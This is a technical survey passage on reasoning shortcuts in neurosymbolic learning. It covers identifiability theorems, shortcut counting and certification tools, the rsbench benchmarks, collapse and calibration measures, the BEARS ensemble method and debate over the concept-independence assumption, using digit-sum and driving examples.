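The analysis also covers Abductive Learning, which picks its training targets by their distance from the network's current guess. Yang and colleagues found that the choice of distance affects the risk, and that the risk is lower than for other approaches if the distance is always zero. This may seem odd, because a distance of zero makes every consistent vector an equally good target and discards the network's guess.

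The driving task suggests an explanation. If the method chooses at random among the seven vectors that mean "stop", a network that fits these choices gives each a probability of 1/7 in every stopping scene. The network still predicts the label with certainty, and the concept loss is log 7, about 1.9. It has not learned to recognise pedestrians, but it no longer confidently predicts a red light in their place. In both remedies, the lower risk can come from uncertainty rather than from better concepts.

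Marconato and colleagues note that abduction is not guaranteed to find the true concepts. In their summary, it succeeds on digit sums but fails on BDD-OIA.

### One solution or several

He and Li (2025) took a more direct approach by turning the task into a derived constraint satisfaction problem, a set of equations or rules whose unknowns are the concepts the network could assign. The task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution. If it has more than one, even infinite data cannot identify the true concepts from the labels. Marconato and colleagues also describe this approach.

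By this test, the tiny digit task with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 becomes learnable for a shared digit reader only once further sums reduce its 60 solutions to one. The test is close to the counting theorem, except that He and Li count only the shortcuts that cause errors on the training distribution. Their result also covers tasks with more than one solution, where the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions differ.

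For instance, if the only further sum is 5 + 5 = 10, the six remaining solutions differ only on the digits 3 and 2. If the three sums are equally common, these digits make up two of every six images, so the concept error is at most one third. A model can therefore learn most of a task's concepts even when the task fails the learnability test.

The table shows the results of the tests on four tasks, assuming that all combinations in each task are equally common. The last column gives the number of readings that fit every label when one network reads each part separately.

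| Task | k-unambiguous rule? | Knowledge complexity | Maximum | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR | No | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Three-bit XOR | Yes | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| MNIST-Add | Yes | 93.3 | 99 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Yes | 92.0 | 99 | 36 |

The last two tasks have almost the same knowledge complexity, although one has no shortcuts for a shared reader and the other has 35. Knowledge complexity depends only on the rules and on how common each label is, not on the extractor, and the missing digit pairs barely change it. Yang and colleagues' theorem is correct for all four tasks, because an unrestricted extractor has shortcuts in each of them, but knowledge complexity is a poor predictor of what a shared reader will learn.

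### From no deterministic shortcuts to none at all

For predictors based on probabilistic logic, a task without deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts at all. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended this result to other inference layers in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, a paper mainly about models that learn their rules.

Their condition, extremality, concerns any two concept vectors c and c′ that lead to different labels. If the network gives probability λ to c and 1 − λ to c′, with λ strictly between 0 and 1, then

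max β(λc + (1 − λ)c′) < max(max β(c), max β(c′)),

where max β is the probability of the most probable label. When each concept vector determines one label, the right-hand side is 1. The condition then means that a network can't hedge between concepts with different labels and still be certain of the label.

Marconato and colleagues state the resulting theorem under the same assumptions as the counting theorem. If the inference layer satisfies extremality and there are no deterministic shortcuts, any predictor that maximizes the likelihood has the correct concepts.

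Suppose an optimal network divides its probability between two vectors for some true combination g. If the two vectors lead to different labels, extremality keeps the label probability below 1, so the network was not optimal. If they lead to the same label, that label must be the correct one, and at least one of the two vectors is not g. A map that sends g to this wrong vector and changes nothing else would get every label right. If the extractor could learn this map, it would be a deterministic shortcut, and the theorem assumes there are none.

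Marconato and colleagues write that Logic Tensor Networks satisfy extremality if their fuzzy operators come from t-norms (a standard family of fuzzy versions of "and") and the matching versions of "or". This seems too broad because the family includes Łukasiewicz logic, in which "or" adds two degrees of truth and caps the result at 1.

Suppose a car uses one pedestrian detector on the images from its two cameras. The car must stop if either image shows a pedestrian, but in the training scenes the pedestrian is always in both images or in neither. Of the four deterministic ways to read the images, only the correct one fits both kinds of scene, so there are no deterministic shortcuts. But with the Łukasiewicz "or", a detector that gives every pedestrian a value of 0.5 gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for "stop", a perfect score. It fails when a pedestrian appears in just one image, because "stop" then gets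 0.5. The probabilistic "or" would give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 in the training scenes, so training would keep raising the detector's value towards 1.

The count is also rarely zero without some remedy. For an unrestricted extractor, it is zero only if every concept vector has its own label and appears in the training data. The overview gives an example with two binary concepts and the label 2c₁ + c₂, which has a different value for each of the four combinations. Most tasks have far fewer labels than concept vectors, so the theorem is mainly useful for confirming that a set of remedies is sufficient.

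### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treated shortcuts as symmetries of the constraints, meaning changes to the concepts that leave every constraint satisfied. They assumed that the network gives each thing the same name wherever it appears and, in most of the theory, that it gives different things different names.

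Suppose a network reads images of the digits 0 to 3, and f(n) is its reading of images of n. The constraints f(0) + f(3) = 3 and f(1) + f(2) = 3 have eight solutions that use each digit once, and seven of them are shortcuts. One shortcut reads 1 as 2 and 2 as 1, which still satisfies the constraints because 2 + 1 is also 3.

The paper's discrimination property excludes such exchanges. A set of constraints has the property if swapping two concept values in a valid solution never produces another valid solution. A task without shortcuts must have it, because if only one solution is valid, a swap produces a different assignment, which must break some constraint.

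The property is not sufficient, as a case with three digits shows. Suppose that the constraints are

f(1) = f(0) + 1 and f(2) = f(1) + 1,

where counting goes from 2 back to 0. The correct reading satisfies both. So does a network that reads 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 2 and 0, and one that reads them as 2, 0 and 1. Any two of these solutions differ on all three digits, while a swap changes only two, so no swap leads from one to another. The constraints have the discrimination property and still allow two shortcuts.

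The number of concept labels needed to remove a symmetry depends on the kind of symmetry. In the three-digit case, a single label such as f(0) = 0 determines the other values of f. In the four-digit case, f(0) = 0 also fixes f(3) = 3 but leaves 1 and 2 interchangeable, so a second label is necessary. Takemura and colleagues proved that identifying one of N solutions takes at least log N / log r labels, rounded up, where r is the number of concept values. For eight solutions and four digits, the minimum is two labels.

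### Certifying a task

No simple property is known to guarantee that a task has no shortcuts, so Takemura and colleagues check each task by exhaustive search. They use answer set programming, in which a person writes down rules and a solver finds every assignment that satisfies them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Tell the solver that each network output must get exactly one concept value and, optionally, that each value must be used exactly once.
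2. Add the constraints from the task. For f(0) + f(3) = 3, the program forbids any pair of values with a different sum.
3. Check that the intended solution satisfies every constraint. If it doesn't, the constraints themselves contain an error.
4. Exclude the intended solution and search for another. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind it searched for. Otherwise, every solution it finds is a shortcut.

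Takemura and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the right answer when it enforces one-to-one naming. The problem is coNP-complete in general, so a given shortcut is quick to check, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists. In their tests on eight tasks, with up to 21 outputs and a cap of 10,000 solutions, the solver took less than a second.

| Task | Shortcuts, names may repeat | Shortcuts, one-to-one names |
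|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |

The first row agrees with the hand count of 36 valid readings. The only shortcut that remains under one-to-one naming is the complete exchange of even and odd digits.

MNIST-Half shows the risk of relying on the one-to-one assumption. It uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four sums right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. This shortcut gives 2 and 4 the same name, so the one-to-one search excludes it and certifies the task as safe. Trained networks often collapse concepts this way, so the search that allows repeated names is more useful. However, even that search does not cover an unrestricted extractor, which can read the same digit differently depending on the image beside it.

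A certificate remains valid when the task gains more constraints, because these can only remove solutions. For the same reason, a shortcut may disappear when constraints are added. The BDD-OIA result comes from eight hand-written scenes, and the full data set might exclude some of the shortcuts that the solver found. Takemura and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing one concept at a time. Fixing two digits was enough for MNIST-EvenOdd, but on BDD-OIA their greedy method succeeded only after fixing all 21 concepts.

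### Perfect fits and finite data

These results belong to two lines of theory. Identifiability theory, which includes the counting theorem and extremality, studies the best possible solutions with unlimited data. It can show exactly which wrong solutions a remedy removes, alone or combined with other remedies, but it guarantees nothing about a network that falls short of the optimum. When DeepProbLog was trained on MNIST-EvenOdd with labels for 4 and 9, the correct reading was the only optimum, yet the network still misread nearly everything.

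Learning theory bounds the concept error of imperfect networks trained on finite data. It also applies to remedies such as smoothing, which change the optimum and may prevent the model from ever reaching the highest likelihood. But its positive results need stronger assumptions. Marconato and colleagues say that extending Wang, Tsamoura and Roth's bound beyond factorised extractors and uniting the two approaches in one theory are both open problems. Neither approach predicts which solution gradient descent will find when several fit.

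Both theories also guarantee little about concept combinations that never occur in training. Learning theory averages the error over the training distribution, where such combinations have probability zero, so a network can misread all of them without affecting the bound. In identifiability theory, an unrestricted extractor can map an unseen combination to anything, and every wrong mapping counts as a shortcut. The number of shortcuts is therefore never zero, so the theorem never applies. A factorised extractor avoids the problem if it has learned every part correctly, because a new pair of digits consists of two familiar images.

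Driving models do not have that protection. The 21 binary concepts in BDD-OIA have about 2.1 million possible combinations, and the training set has about 16,000 frames, so it covers less than 1% of them, though many of the combinations could not occur on a real road.

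## 2024: A benchmark suite and tools for measuring shortcuts

A predictor trained on a task that allows shortcuts may or may not have learned one. Comparing its predicted concepts with annotated ones shows whether it did, and Marconato and colleagues recommend this check wherever annotations exist. Label accuracy isn't enough, because a shortcut fits the labels as well as the correct concepts do. However, most data sets have no concept annotations, and those in BDD-OIA are unreliable for left turns.

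*A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti et al., 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks that allow shortcuts and come with annotated concepts. The suite also includes code for measuring concept quality and a program, countrss, that counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a model.

### Tasks with known concepts

rsbench has three kinds of task: arithmetic, logic and driving.

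| Task | Input | Concepts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNMath | Handwritten digits | The value of each digit | The results of several equations |
| MNLogic | Handwritten 0s and 1s | The value of each bit | Whether a logical formula is true |
| Kand-Logic | Pictures of three coloured shapes each | The shape and colour of each object | Whether all the pictures follow the same pattern |
| CLE4EVR | A computer-generated 3D scene | Each object's shape, colour, size and material | Whether two objects match in shape and colour |
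| BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA | A driving scene | 21 yes-or-no concepts | Which of four actions are safe |

Except for BDD-OIA, which consists of real photographs, the tasks come with generators that let researchers choose which combinations of concepts appear in training. In MNLogic, researchers can also replace the default rule, XOR, with random formulas that have a chosen number of bits and clauses. This lets them check how common shortcuts are in rules not designed to cause them.

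Kand-Logic is named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky. In the ready-made version, each input consists of three pictures with three objects each, and a typical pattern is that all the objects in a picture have the same colour. Each object has one of three shapes and one of three colours, so there are 9⁹ (about 387 million) possible descriptions of the nine objects, but the label is only yes or no. Factorisation is also harder than with digits, because an object's shape and colour occupy the same pixels. A network can therefore confuse shape with colour whenever either is enough to give the right answer.

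CLE4EVR uses the same kind of scene as the continual-learning experiments, but its default rule instead checks whether at least two objects have the same shape and colour. Shape and colour each have ten values and are interchangeable in this rule, so a network can report every colour as a shape and every shape as a colour without changing any label.

rsbench also includes two ready-made versions of MNIST-Add from earlier papers, MNIST-EvenOdd and MNIST-Half. Both have a separate test set of digit pairs that never occur in training. In MNIST-Half, whose training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, the digits 0 and 1 have only one valid reading each. The *rsbench* website lists three valid ways to read the other digits:

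| Reading | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 |

All three get every training sum right. Ignoring order, the digits from 0 to 4 form eleven other pairs, and both shortcuts get all of them wrong except 1 + 1. The separate test set therefore exposes either shortcut even without concept annotations, although it needs labels for pairs outside the training data.

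The list assumes that the network can output only the digits from 0 to 4. If it can output any digit, it can also read 2 as 0, 1 or 5, with its readings of 3 and 4 changing to match, which doubles the number of valid readings to six. A reported count should therefore specify the allowed outputs.

### A synthetic driving set

Researchers cannot control what appears in BDD-OIA, because its frames show whatever the cameras recorded. They cannot request a pedestrian without a red light, or remove every scene that has both. When a model trained on BDD-OIA has poor concepts, the cause could be a shortcut, a concept that is hard to see, or a wrong annotation.

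Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA to remove some of these problems. It has the same 21 concepts and four actions as BDD-OIA and, by default, the same rules, but its images are street scenes rendered in the 3D program Blender. The generator chooses a label, then concepts that lead to that label under the rules, and then draws a scene containing them, so the concept annotations are correct by construction. The choice of concept combinations determines which shortcuts a model can learn. The ready-made version has 6,820 images for training, 1,464 for validation and 1,464 for testing.

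Another 1,000 images turn the ambulance example from 2023 into a data set to test what happens when the rules change. According to the *rsbench* website, they add an emergency variable. In an emergency, the vehicle may cross a red light. Otherwise, the usual rules for stopping and turning apply.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), which used SDD-OIA to study reasoning with vision-language models, lists the same numbers of images but describes the last 1,000 as containing combinations of actions that the generator held out of training. That would test whether a model can handle new scenes under the old rules, whereas the emergency exception tests whether its concepts still work under new rules. The paper also counts an answer as correct only if all four actions are right, so its accuracies are not comparable with F1 scores averaged over the actions.

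According to the website, models learn similar shortcuts on SDD-OIA and BDD-OIA. But SDD-OIA's rendered scenes are more uniform than the real streets photographed in BDD-OIA, so a remedy that works on SDD-OIA still needs testing on BDD-OIA.

### Counting shortcuts before training

The 2023 formula gives the number of deterministic shortcuts in a task, but checking the maps one by one soon becomes impossible. With four binary concepts, an unrestricted extractor has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible maps. The countrss tool avoids listing them by turning the task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the valid maps. Existing programs called model counters can count these solutions.

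The method starts by writing each map as a table of zeros and ones. The table has a row for every value of every true concept and a column for every value of every learned one, and a 1 means that the network turns the row's value into the column's value. In the small driving task with only red lights and pedestrians, the swap looks like this:

| | Learned: red light | Learned: no red light | Learned: pedestrian | Learned: no pedestrian |
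|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True: no red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True: pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True: no pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The count then takes four steps:

1. Create a true-or-false variable for each of the 16 cells.
2. Add clauses that allow only tables describing a proper map. Each row, for instance, must contain exactly one 1.
3. For each combination of true concepts in the training data, add clauses requiring the learned concepts to give the correct label under the rules.
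4. Pass the whole formula to a model counter, and subtract 1 for the correct map.

The swap passes the third step for every scene. With only a pedestrian in the road, for example, the table gives "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the rule still outputs "stop". Another table might keep red lights correct but map both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". It leads to the right label when there is a red light, but to "go" when there is only a pedestrian, so the clauses for that scene exclude it.

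Bortolotti and colleagues give counts for AND, where the label is 1 only if all the bits are 1, and for XOR. The figures, which include the correct map, match a hand calculation for three bits:

| Combinations in the training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 6 | 24 |
| One, with the label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One, with the label 0 | 336 | 192 |

The three true bits can be matched with the three learned bits in 3! = 6 ways. For each matched pair, the network can keep the bit, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1. That gives 6 × 4³ = 384 tables before any training data. A single XOR example rules out half of them. A single AND example with the label 1 requires all three learned bits to be 1, which leaves one table in eight. An AND example with the label 0 rules out only the eighth of the tables that set all three learned bits to 1. With all eight combinations, AND allows only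 the six ways of rearranging the bits. XOR also allows the network to flip any two of them, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 tables.

In the 2023 experiments, the network read each bit from a known position, so it could not rearrange the bits. Without rearrangements, AND has no shortcuts and XOR has only the three that flip two bits. The larger counts, which include rearrangements, suit tasks such as driving, where the input does not determine which object belongs to which concept.

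For realistic tasks, even counting the solutions exactly takes too long, so countrss uses an approximate counter called ApproxMC. It adds random constraints that each remove about half the solutions, until few enough remain to list. If 37 solutions are left after ten constraints, the estimate is 37 × 2¹⁰, or 37,888. The user chooses how close the estimate must be to the true number and with what probability. Takemura and colleagues later used answer set programming to certify whether any shortcut exists at all.

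Automatic counting also guards against arithmetic mistakes. The *rsbench* website and *Right for the Right Reasons* both repeat the 2023 appendix's count of 49 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd, but the correct count is 35.

### What a factorised count leaves out

countrss assumes a factorised extractor, in which each learned concept depends on a single true one. Marconato and colleagues note that without this assumption the formula would need far more variables than current solvers can handle. The 21 binary concepts of BDD-OIA have 42 values, so a factorised table has 42 × 42 = 1,764 cells. A table for an unrestricted extractor needs a row and a column for each of the 2.1 million combinations, which makes about 4.4 trillion cells.

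This is a serious restriction because it excludes the best-known shortcut, in which a network reports every pedestrian as a red light. The network's red-light concept then depends on two true concepts, which a factorised table cannot represent. With red lights and pedestrians as the only concepts, there are 2 valid factorised maps, the correct one and the one that swaps the two concepts. An unrestricted extractor has 3³ = 27 valid maps, since it can send each of the three stopping situations to any of the three. Three-bit AND has no factorised shortcuts when the positions are known, but it has more than 800,000 for an unrestricted extractor, as many as the driving task with three concepts.

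The number from countrss is therefore a lower bound on the shortcuts available to a model that processes the whole image. A large count is a good reason to expect such a model to learn a shortcut, but a count of zero doesn't show that it won't.

### The collapse score

After training, researchers with annotated test data can measure concept accuracy or F1. These scores show how many concepts are wrong but not whether the network has merged them. rsbench adds a measure for this, the collapse score:

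collapse = 1 − p/m.

Here m is the number of possible concept vectors, and p is how many of them the network uses on the test data. With k binary concepts, m is 2ᵏ if every combination occurs in the test data.

In the small driving task, m is 4. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light uses only "neither" and "red light only", so p is 2 and the collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights uses all four vectors, so its collapse is 1 − 4/4 = 0. A network with perfect concepts also has a collapse of 0, so the score cannot detect a pure swap.

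The same thing happens on MNIST-EvenOdd, where one can calculate every measure by hand for a given reading of the digits. The table gives the results for the correct reading and four others that fit all the training sums. Collapse here refers to single digits, so m is 10. The last column covers the 84 ordered pairs of digits that never occur in training.

| Reading | Digits read correctly | Collapse | New pairs with the correct sum |
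|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Even digits and odd digits exchanged | 0% | 0 | 40% |
| Odd digits correct, even digits read as odd ones | 50% | 0.5 | 25% |
| The example on the *rsbench* website, which uses only odd digits | 0% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Only 2, 4 and 6 used | 0% | 0.7 | 10% |

All five have perfect label accuracy on the training pairs. The exchange gets 40% of the new pairs right without reading any digit correctly, because it raises some digits by five and lowers others by five, and these errors cancel in many sums. The next reading gets half the digits right but fewer of the new sums. No single column shows all these differences, which is a good reason to report concept accuracy, collapse and results on new combinations together.

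Another weakness of the formula is that it counts a concept vector as used if the network predicts it even once, so a network that merges two concepts in 999 images out of 1,000 can still score 0 because of one stray prediction. The score is also useful on BDD-OIA only if m is limited to the concept combinations that occur. The 4,572 test frames can contain at most 0.2% of the 2.1 million possible combinations, so if m included all of them, a perfect model would seem to have collapsed almost completely.

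### What the trained models learned

Earlier experiments had mostly covered neurosymbolic predictors. Bortolotti and colleagues tested two of these, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, alongside models that do not receive the rules. These included concept-bottleneck models, which also predict named concepts first but learn the step from concepts to labels, and ordinary neural networks, which predict the label directly from the image. The comparison also included CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with captions.

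Ordinary neural networks have no named concepts to compare with the annotations, so the evaluation used concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that separate images with a concept from images without it. This makes comparisons with neurosymbolic models less direct. A clear direction for "pedestrian" shows that the network has information about pedestrians, but not that it uses this information to choose an action. A poor result may be due to the method or the example images rather than the network.

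Bortolotti and colleagues concluded that obtaining good concepts is still "a far-from-solved problem" for both neural and neurosymbolic models. Removing the rules therefore doesn't solve the problem. A model without them has even more freedom, since it can learn rules that produce the right labels from wrong concepts.

The XOR results on MNLogic show that models can have a low collapse score and still get the concepts wrong. Collapse was only about 0.01, so the models used nearly every combination of bits, but concept accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Judged only by label accuracy and collapse, these models would have looked nearly perfect. Flips and rearrangements would produce this pattern, because neither reduces the number of combinations in use. A network that flips a bit is always wrong about it, and one that confuses two unrelated bits is right about half the time. Averaged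 over all 24 valid tables for three-bit XOR, concept accuracy is exactly 50%.

### Comparing several models without annotations

Measuring concept accuracy and collapse requires annotated concepts. For data without them, Marconato and colleagues describe a check that needs only labels. The check is to train several predictors from different starting points until all of them have high label accuracy, then compare the concepts they assign to the same inputs. If a task has many shortcuts, different predictors are likely to learn different ones.

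A common way to measure disagreement is to average the concept distributions of the r predictors and calculate the entropy of the result:

H( (1/r) Σⱼ pⱼ(C | x) ).

Suppose one driving model has the right concepts, another swaps pedestrians and red lights, and each assigns probability 1 to its concept predictions. For a scene with only a pedestrian, their average gives probability 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only", so the entropy is 1 bit. For an empty road or a scene with both a pedestrian and a red light, the models agree and the entropy is 0. On MNIST-Half, three models that each learned one of the three listed readings would agree on images of 0 and 1 and disagree on images of 2, 3 and 4. The check can therefore show which concepts are in doubt. Some later methods use such a group of models to make the predictions.

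If two models fit the labels perfectly but assign different concepts to the training data, the task has shortcuts and at least one of the models learned one. Without shortcuts, all optimal models would assign the same concepts to that data. Real models don't fit the labels perfectly, so they may disagree because of ordinary errors. The entropy is also high when every model is unsure in the same way, so it helps to look at the individual predictions too.

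Agreement does not mean the models are right, however, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. In two-bit XOR with a shared reader, the only valid readings are the correct one and the one that flips every bit. If training finds each half the time, five models agree in one case out of 16, and in half of those cases all five have learned the flipped reading. Training more models makes agreement rarer, but models that agree still have only a 50% chance of being right.

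The images can worsen the problem by favouring a particular mistake. In the continual-learning experiments, networks very often read a handwritten 4 as a 9, which determined how they read the other even digits. Several networks trained on those sums might agree almost perfectly and still misread every even digit.

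## 2024 to 2026: Models that report uncertainty about ambiguous concepts

Comparing several trained networks can show which concepts are ambiguous, but each network usually assigns high probability to one interpretation, even when another fits the labels equally well. Most remedies try to make the network learn the correct interpretation. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues set a more modest goal, which is for the model to spread its probability over the possible interpretations when the labels and rules cannot determine which is correct.

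Suppose a driving model cannot distinguish pedestrians from red lights. If it reports a red light with certainty whenever someone steps into the road, its users have no way to notice the problem. If it instead gives "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each, it still cannot distinguish the two, but users can see that they should not rely on either concept.

A shortcut-aware model is accurate and confident about concepts that no shortcut affects and has low confidence in the rest. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues also require it to keep its label accuracy and to work without expensive concept annotations.

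They measure confidence with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|, summed over all bins B.

Here |B| is the number of predictions in a bin and n is the total number of predictions. If a network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 60 of them right, its calibration error is 0.3.

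### An ensemble of conflicting shortcuts

BEARS, the method in the paper, builds on the earlier result that every optimal probabilistic predictor is a mixture of deterministic maps. A model can therefore represent uncertainty by mixing maps that disagree. Suppose one network labels both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another labels both as pedestrians. Each network has a shortcut and assigns probability 1 to the concepts it predicts. For a scene with only a pedestrian, the average of their predictions assigns 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only", and the probability of "stop" is still 1.

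An ordinary ensemble may not contain such a pair, because all its members can learn the same shortcut. BEARS trains the members one after another and rewards each new one for disagreeing with the others. Member t maximises

log p_t(y | x; K) + γ₁ × KL(p_t(C | x) ‖ p̄(C | x)) + γ₂ × H(p_t(C | x)),

averaged over the training examples. The first term rewards correct labels. In the second, p̄ is the average concept distribution of members 1 to t, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new member is from that average. The third term rewards uncertainty within the new member itself. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

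If both members assign probability 1 to "red light only", the KL term is 0. If the second member instead assigns probability 1 to "pedestrian only", the average is split equally between the two and the term reaches its maximum, log 2. The label term keeps the members from disagreeing in ways that give the wrong label, such as predicting an empty road, which would give "go" instead of "stop".

The weights need careful tuning. If they are too small, the members converge on a single shortcut, and if they are too large, the members differ but fit the labels poorly. On the digit tasks, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues set γ₂ to zero. On BDD-OIA, disagreement alone did not produce enough variety, so the researchers relied mostly on the entropy term.

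They proved that a large enough ensemble can reach the highest entropy compatible with correct labels, but it may need as many members as there are valid maps, a number with hundreds of digits for BDD-OIA. In practice they used 20 members for BDD-OIA and five for the other tasks, reasoning that even two networks help if they disagree about the ambiguous concepts.

### How well the confidence matches the accuracy

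The table gives concept calibration errors in percent. The middle column shows the best result from four general methods for reducing overconfidence: an ordinary deep ensemble, two methods that vary the weights or neurons of one trained network, and a model that predicts a normal distribution for each concept.

| Task | Predictor | Alone | Best general method | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 69 | 64 | 37 |
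| MNIST-Half | Semantic Loss | 71 | 59 | 38 |
| MNIST-Half | Logic Tensor Networks | 70 | 55 | 36 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 81 | 65 | 25 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 82 | 73 | 34 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 84 | 68 | 58 |

BEARS had the lowest error in every row. Methods that vary a single trained network have trouble here because they try weights close to the trained ones, while a different shortcut may need very different weights. On MNIST-Half, the predictors read about 43% of digits correctly, so their confidence can exceed their accuracy by at most 57 points. An error of about 70% is above that limit and was probably calculated differently, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging one model.

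BEARS changed DeepProbLog's confidence but not its accuracy. With and without BEARS, DeepProbLog classified 43% of the digits correctly and got about 6% of the new pairs right. A network with either of the task's two shortcuts would get the same scores if each MNIST-Half sum occurs in both orders. The seven training pairs then contain 14 digits, and the network classifies only the six 0s and 1s correctly. Of the 18 new pairs, it gets only 1 + 1 right.

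The BEARS paper also measured uncertainty for each digit value and found it low only for 0. Images of 1 have a single valid reading, but the measure averages over all images how unsure the model is that a digit is a 1. One of the shortcuts makes the model read 3 as 1, so images of 3 raise the uncertainty for 1, and a prediction of 1 is doubtful.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, BEARS raised DeepProbLog's label accuracy from 71% to 93%, but it also raised the label calibration error from 11% to 21%. On BDD-OIA, label F1 fell from 72% to 70%, while concept F1 rose from 34% to 42%.

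The paper reports much better calibration on BDD-OIA when it groups the concepts by action. The calibration error fell from 75% to 14% for moving forward and stopping, from 79% to 10% for right turns, and from 59% to 2% for left turns. These figures cannot be averages of the errors for single concepts, because the average over all 21 concepts was still 58%. That figure is high, and it is more relevant than the grouped ones for deciding whether to trust a single concept such as pedestrian.

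The main drawback is that training time grows with the number of members. On MNIST-Half, a training step for the fifth member took 0.073 seconds, compared with 0.011 seconds for DeepProbLog alone.

### Why independent outputs cannot express this doubt

BEARS needs several networks because of a restriction on each one. Most neurosymbolic predictors assume that the concepts are statistically independent given the input:

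p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(c_k | x).

An extractor can make this independence assumption without being factorised. The BDD-OIA network uses the whole frame for every concept, but still outputs a separate probability for each. The assumption greatly reduces computation. With 21 binary concepts, the network outputs 21 probabilities instead of one for each of about 2.1 million combinations.

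Suppose a pedestrian is in view and the training label is "stop". The network gives a red light probability r and a pedestrian probability p. Under independence, the probability that neither is present is (1 − r)(1 − p), so

p(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p).

| Red light (r) | Pedestrian (p) | Neither | Stop | Loss, −log p(stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
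| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As calculated earlier, an even split leaves a probability of 0.25 for an empty road. The loss reaches zero only if r or p is exactly 1, so the network can give one concept an intermediate probability only if it gives the other a probability of 1, as it does in the third row for a red light that does not exist.

Training also favours whichever concept already has the higher probability. If r is 0.3 and p is 0.8, raising p by 0.01 adds 0.007 to the probability of "stop", while raising r by the same amount adds 0.002. A wrong concept that is slightly more probable early in training can therefore end up with a probability close to 1.

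Averaging avoids the problem if each member first computes its probabilities for whole combinations. If one member is certain of "red light only" and another is certain of "pedestrian only", their average gives the empty road zero probability. Averaging r and p first and then multiplying would again give the empty road a probability of 0.25.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved a general version of this result. An independent model gives an answer probability 1 exactly when the concepts it is certain about are enough to guarantee that answer. In logic, such a partial assignment is called an implicant. For "stop", a pedestrian or a red light is enough. For a sum of 8, no single digit is enough, so the network must be certain of both.

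This also makes training harder, because the best solutions can be isolated from each other. To move from (3, 5) to (5, 3) on a pair labelled 8, a network might pass through a point where each image has probability 0.5 of being a 3 and 0.5 of being a 5, which gives the correct sum a probability of only 0.5. The loss is higher there, so gradient descent is unlikely to cross such a region, even if the reading on the other side is correct.

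Van Krieken and colleagues examined where training ends up, using a single traffic light and the rule that red and green cannot both be on. Models that treated the two colours as independent always became certain that at least one light was off, although the rule does not determine which. Models with a separate probability for each combination could represent any uncertainty among the three allowed states, but training still pushed them towards certainty. A small reward for entropy spread their solutions out, and a reward ten times as large pushed nearly all of them to equal probabilities. For the independent models, the reward mainly favoured the state with both lights off.

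### Objections to the argument

One common reply is that an independent distribution becomes dependent once we condition it on the rule. In the driving case, if r = p = 0.5, discarding the empty road and rescaling the rest gives one third each to "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both". Van Krieken and colleagues answered that training does not stop at r = p = 0.5, because the loss is still 0.29 and gradient descent keeps moving r and p until one of them is certain. Conditioning on "stop" would also require the label, which the car does not have while driving.

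In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) objected more strongly, tracing the 2024 conclusions to a non-standard Semantic Loss that leaves out negative examples (those that violate the constraint). In their experiments, assuming independence helped by preventing a winner-take-all effect, in which a model puts all its probability on whichever valid combination is slightly more likely.

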